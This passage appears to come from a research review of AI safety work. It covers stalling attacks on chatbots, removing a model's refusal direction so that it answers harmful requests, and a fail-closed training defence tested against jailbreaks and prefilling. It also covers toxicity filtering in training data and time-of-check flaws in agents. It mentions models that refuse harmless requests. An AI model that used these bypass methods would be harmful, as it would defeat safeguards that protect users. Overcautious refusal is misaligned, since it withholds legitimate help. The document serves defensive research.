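Suppose that 20% of the remaining users leave after each unhelpful reply. The average conversation would then last about 4.5 turns instead of ten, and in the 100-token example it would use about 1,700 tokens instead of 5,500. The 20% figure is invented, but even moderate impatience would remove most of the extra token use. Losing users might still suit an attacker who wants to damage a competitor's service, which is one of the motives the paper lists.

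Studies of simulated users give good reason to expect such a gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were generally more polite and gave more information at once. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulations with 1,000 real conversations and also found simulated users easier to deal with. Such users make the chatbot look better than it is in most evaluations, but in a test of turn amplification they make the attack look stronger.

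*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulators and concludes that they can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Evaluating assistants is different from estimating how long someone will tolerate being stalled. The real conversations Liu and colleagues studied averaged seven user turns, so people sometimes persist, but the researchers had selected conversations with at least four.

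Another weakness is that the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the conversations from which the researchers learned the directions, played the user and judged when to stop. The simulated user in those conversations followed the same instructions as the cooperative user in the audit, so the attack may be partly tuned to that user.

A better audit would let users leave the conversation early. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes an impatient simulated user who becomes more likely to stop answering as the conversation continues. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, measures whether a model keeps asking after it has enough information. Both could make the cost estimates more realistic, though neither replaces a trial with people.

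### What steering can show about causes

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour, but it also changes activations throughout the model, so researchers can't tell from the result alone which of those changes mattered. With steering, they can keep the question and the weights the same and change only the activations along a chosen direction. If the model then stalls on a question it would otherwise have answered, that change caused it to stall.

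Optimization can find a vector that makes a model stall even if the model wouldn't normally produce anything like it. To test whether a model uses the same direction when it stalls without steering, Coalson and colleagues measured Llama3-8B's unsteered activations on prolonged conversations. At the layer with the clearest effect, the activations were 8–51% more similar to the learned direction than in ordinary conversations, and much more similar to it than to random directions.

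The increase was clear only in the middle layers, roughly 7 to 13. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-3B one layer at a time, the earliest layer worked best. Steering may therefore work best outside the layers where a model normally represents stalling, though these results come from two different models. Coalson and colleagues accept that some of their directions may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

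Removing a direction tests whether a model's normal behaviour depends on it. GPT-Neo leaked less when Marchyok and colleagues subtracted their direction, which suggests that some ordinary leakage depends on it. But subtracting any large vector could disrupt a model enough to reduce leaks, and the degenerate text on Enron shows that this subtraction sometimes seriously damaged the model's output. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help distinguish between the two explanations.

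## Tests of defences for refusal, toxic text and agents

Removing an activation direction can reduce leaks of personal details, but removing the refusal direction disables a model's safeguards. The lab's most thoroughly tested defence uses this weakness during training to teach the model other ways to refuse. Of two defences from 2025, one is for models that pick up toxic language from their training data, and the other is for agents that act on outdated information.

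### Refusal that fails closed

Coalson and Hong call a model fail-open if disabling one part of its refusal mechanism is enough to make it answer harmful requests, and fail-closed if the remaining parts still make it refuse. An electronic lock is likewise fail-open if it opens when the power goes out and fail-closed if it stays locked.

Their experiments suggest that ordinary models are fail-open. Four undefended models gave harmful answers to 1.0–2.5% of 200 harmful requests. After the researchers removed a single difference-in-means direction, the models gave harmful answers to 60–92% of them. Earlier research had found that refusal involves several features, but evidently the other features don't work as backups. Jailbreaks also weakened this direction, by up to 83%, which suggests that suppressing it is part of how they work.

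The defence trains a model in ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search starts from difference-in-means and improves the result by optimization.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token while the model reads harmful requests.
3. Retrain the model to refuse without them.

A model could pass this training by refusing everything, so each round also includes 4,700 harmless requests, with no directions removed, and penalises the model for drifting from its original answers. On Gemma2-2B, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, but also raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose a weight of 1.

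Removing several directions at once takes some care, because they can overlap. The researchers build a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together cover all the directions found so far, then replace each activation h with:

h − QQᵀh

If h = (3, 4, 1), r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1, 0), the columns of Q are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and removing both columns from h leaves (0, 0, 1). Removing only r₂ leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which still has a part along r₁. Removing r₁ and then r₂ leaves (−2, 2, 1), which does too. If any of the old directions survives, the model can keep using it to refuse, and training puts less pressure on it to learn a new way.

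Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six jailbreaks. The table also shows how often each model answered harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

| Model | Average attack success, before | After | Dangerous-sounding but harmless requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
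| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across all five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four rival defences. The defended models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the rivals. The 88.5% is an average of about 97% for ordinary requests and 80% for dangerous-sounding ones. Llama2-7B, which was already overcautious, refused more than half of the dangerous-sounding requests after training. The test included only 50 of these requests, and the training data included 200 others from the same collection, an advantage the rival defences may not have had.

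The lab's method is probably only about as robust on these tests as its best rival, latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. The rival's average attack success rate was 0.44 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and it did better on two of the five models. The lab's method has a clearer advantage in handling harmless requests and in computation. Models trained with the rival complied with only 77.6% of harmless requests, and each training update needs about 5.5 times as much computation.

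One jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82%, but two of the rival defences stopped it completely. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may be capable enough to decode the disguised requests, although the larger Qwen2.5-14B mostly resisted them.

The best evidence that the training works as intended comes from Llama3-8B. Removing all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction in each training round, attack success rose to 97%. That variant had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they did not work independently.

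However, the backups from the ten rounds were not equally useful. When the researchers added the directions one at a time while the model processed harmless requests, only three pushed compliance below 10%. The first five were active on harmful requests, and no jailbreak suppressed all five at once, but the last five were barely active. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have trained the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. That would explain the 1%, but the mechanism is still unknown.

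They also tested the method on a more recent model, Granite-4.1-8B, where it reduced average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal, a rival method that trains a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction, reduced it to 0.7%, but the model's compliance with harmless requests fell to 64.9%, compared with 99.8% under the lab's method. None of the models in the study was trained to reason at length before answering, as many current models are. Coalson and Hong warn that reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms, so the method may not work on them without changes.

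### Training against toxic text

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold text it could otherwise write. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop models from learning toxic language, such as hate speech and violent or sexual text. They used influence functions to estimate which parts of the training data were responsible for the toxicity.

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a model with a single weight, the estimate is:

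influence = −f′g / H

Here f′ is how quickly the log-probability of a toxic phrase rises as the weight increases, and g is the slope of the loss on the training example. H is the curvature of the overall loss, which the lab's Hessian-aware training also uses. If f′ = 0.6, g = −1 and H = 2, the influence is 0.3, which is positive, so giving the example more importance would make the toxic phrase more likely. In a real model, H is a table too large to calculate with directly, so the researchers use an approximation.

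Influence functions did not help much when used in the standard way. Deleting the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and retraining the model reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the examples reduced it by 33% but seriously damaged the model's language ability. Common words and punctuation often received high scores, and a long document could contain only a few toxic words.

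IF-Guide makes three main changes. It subtracts each example's influence on harmless text, scores individual tokens instead of whole documents, and penalises the model for predicting the flagged tokens instead of deleting them. The training loss becomes:

loss = −Σ log p(unflagged tokens) + λ Σ log p(flagged tokens)

Training to minimise this loss makes the unflagged tokens more probable and the flagged ones less probable. The researchers set λ to 1 and flagged at most 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of those with high scores.

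To measure toxicity, they had each model complete a prompt 25 times and scored the completions with a classifier. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the table shows how often at least one of the 25 completions was toxic. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Defence | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
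|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing toxic passages from the data | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Second model that steers word choice | 13.8% | Not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

On the four models trained from scratch, IF-Guide made toxic completions 6.8 to 10.4 times less common by this measure. The average score of the worst completion fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same classifier selected the toxic examples used to calculate influence and scored the results. When measured with a classifier trained to detect subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, the improvement on Pythia-1B was smaller, at 2.2 to 2.4 times. On two other sets of prompts, the method that uses a second model to steer word choice usually did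 better than IF-Guide, though it slows down every reply.

Fluency fell most for Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger drops in bigger models to limited training data. When they applied IF-Guide to models that had already been trained, toxicity fell almost as much and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This is a better trade-off in practice, although it means correcting a model that has already learned toxic language, which the method was meant to avoid.

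Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would also take 145 hours on one data-centre processor. Using a model with 160 million parameters as a stand-in, along with other shortcuts, cut this to 7.5 hours with little loss of effectiveness. The researchers still consider the method impractical for commercial models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. At the faster speed, though, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor hours, which a large company could afford. It is less clear whether such a small stand-in would flag the right tokens for a model a thousand times its size, since the largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters.

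### Agents and files that change

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a contract in a shared folder and email it to a client if the price is right. The agent reads the file and finds no problem, but someone changes the price before the agent sends the email, so the client receives a version the agent never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. The person who edits the file may be an attacker or a colleague making a correction, and needs no access to the model or the user's instructions.

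Programmers have dealt with this kind of flaw for decades, often by making the check and the action a single operation that nothing can interrupt. The flaw is harder to avoid in agents because a language model has to process the result of one tool before it chooses the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average gap of 1.70 seconds between the two actions in vulnerable pairs in a simulated version of Slack, the workplace messaging service.

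Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, adapts an existing collection of 97 agent tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They excluded tasks about malicious instructions and tasks needing fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. They labelled these by hand and found 56 potentially vulnerable, meaning that an early step reads something and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. The label covers any change that could invalidate the agent's assumption, whether or not anyone would gain from it.

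The researchers tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, running the agent:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor compared the agent's actions with a list of risky tool pairs, which GPT-4o had compiled from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
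- Fusing two risky tools into one reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Fusing tools is the most effective of the three, but it prevents the model from reasoning between the check and the action. It suits checks that ordinary code can make, such as whether a meeting room is still free, but wouldn't suit the contract example if the agent had to judge whether the terms were acceptable. It also depends on the monitor to identify which tools to fuse, and the monitor misses most vulnerable sequences.

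With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are shares of the 66 tasks, the number fell from about eight runs to five, which is too few to judge much about how well the combination works. It is also unclear why the starting figure is only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, the combined result leaves out most of the vulnerable runs.

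The study's main contribution is therefore to describe the problem and provide a way to test for it. In the blog post *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the study "a nice piece of research". One of his readers found the examples rather tame and asked whether the aim was to prevent errors or attacks. The benchmark's labels cover both, so they can't show how often an attacker could do serious harm.

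Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, calls *Mind the Gap* the first dedicated study of such flaws in LLM agents. Rashidi groups it with research on permissions that last too long and tools that change after approval, because in each case a system checks something once and then keeps trusting it. Rashidi adds that later work found the same flaw in ten browser agents and "many real websites".

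That later work, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used five real websites and nine test pages. It studies the gap between when an agent views a web page and when it next clicks, which can last several seconds or more, whereas Lilienthal and Hong studied the gap between one tool call and the next. All ten agents failed when a price or other information changed during the gap. Three of them resisted layout changes because they selected a specific button or link instead of a position on the screen.

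Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. One agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence, but had no failures in ten runs of each case with it. The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds. Warning the agent in its instructions made no measurable difference, which fits the weak result for rewritten requests in the earlier study. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent, so the defence may be frustrating to use on busy websites.

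### Attackers who adapt

Defences often do well against existing attacks but fail against attacks adapted to them. Of the lab's three defences, fail-closed alignment had by far the most demanding tests. Coalson and Hong optimized three of the six jailbreaks separately against each defended model, and none of the three succeeded more than 4.0% of the time. The 21.5% success rate on Gemma2-9B came from an attack that doesn't adapt to the model. Preparing attacks took about 80% of the project's 5,200 hours of processor time, and training took 6%.

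These three attacks were not designed with the defence in mind. An attacker with white-box access could look for a refusal direction that the ten rounds had missed. When the researchers searched the finished models for a new direction and removed it, attack success stayed at or below 1.5% on three of the four models tested but reached 17% on Llama3-8B. Attack success on Llama3-8B had been 1% with all ten of its training directions removed, but that result did not rule out another direction whose removal would weaken refusal.

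Two other tests gave the attacker more power. In one, the attacker could write the first few words of the model's reply, as anyone running a downloaded model can. The defence reduced the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time. In the other, the attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request. The defence reduced the success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. Two rival defences did slightly better on Gemma2-2B. A persistent attacker's chance of success is therefore much higher than the 1.6% average.

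Coalson and colleagues tested IF-Guide more narrowly, using one optimized attack with 100 prompts on a model with 410 million parameters. With IF-Guide, the model produced toxic text 22% of the time, compared with 39–43% for the undefended model and one trained on preferred replies. In a separate steering experiment on Pythia-1B, adding the model's toxicity direction had no effect, but subtracting it made at least one completion toxic for every prompt. The model seems to rely partly on that direction to suppress toxic text, so IF-Guide may itself be fail-open against someone who can alter the activations.

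Lilienthal and Hong counted vulnerable sequences and measured the time available to exploit them, but did not test a live attacker. Someone editing a file by hand would rarely hit a gap of 0.07 seconds, but a program that kept trying might. The browser study included pages that changed while the agent was planning. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily time a change to fall within the last 0.13 seconds, because planning times vary unpredictably.

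Rashidi criticises the wider research on restricting agents for testing defences only against attacks that the researchers built themselves. As an example of testing by outsiders, the review cites a group that found ways around 69.0–98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects, depending on the type of bypass.
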